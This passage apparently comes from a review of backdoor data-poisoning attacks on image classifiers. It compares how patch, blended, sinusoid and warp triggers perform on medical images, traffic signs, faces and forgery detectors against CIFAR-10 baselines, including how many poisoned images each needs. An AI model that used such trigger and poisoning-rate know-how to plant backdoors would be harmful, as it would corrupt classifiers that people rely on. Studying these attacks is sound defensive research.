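The patch results, unlike the others, come from one researcher using one network. They are good evidence that a patch can work at least as well on small, standardised X-rays as on everyday photographs, but the results might differ for larger medical images. When a tenth of the data was poisoned, the blended picture also worked almost every time on skin-lesion images, as blended patterns generally do on CIFAR-10 at that rate.

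The sinusoid shows the largest gap, but the traffic-sign tests used only 15 to 150 poisoned images, compared with 500 on CIFAR-10. The warp and the mixed amplitudes also did worse with fewer poisoned images. They worked on the full set of skin lesions but mostly failed with 8 poisoned tissue images. In each case, the amount of data may matter more than whether the images are medical.

Worn accessories such as glasses have no real counterpart on CIFAR-10, which contains only animals and vehicles. For faces, it would be more useful to compare a classifier with a complete recognition system, using the same people and accessories. For forgery detectors, nobody seems to have trained the same network separately to recognise objects and to detect fakes, with the same trigger and number of poisoned images. The idea that high-frequency triggers are a special problem for these detectors therefore still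 rests mainly on how the detectors work.
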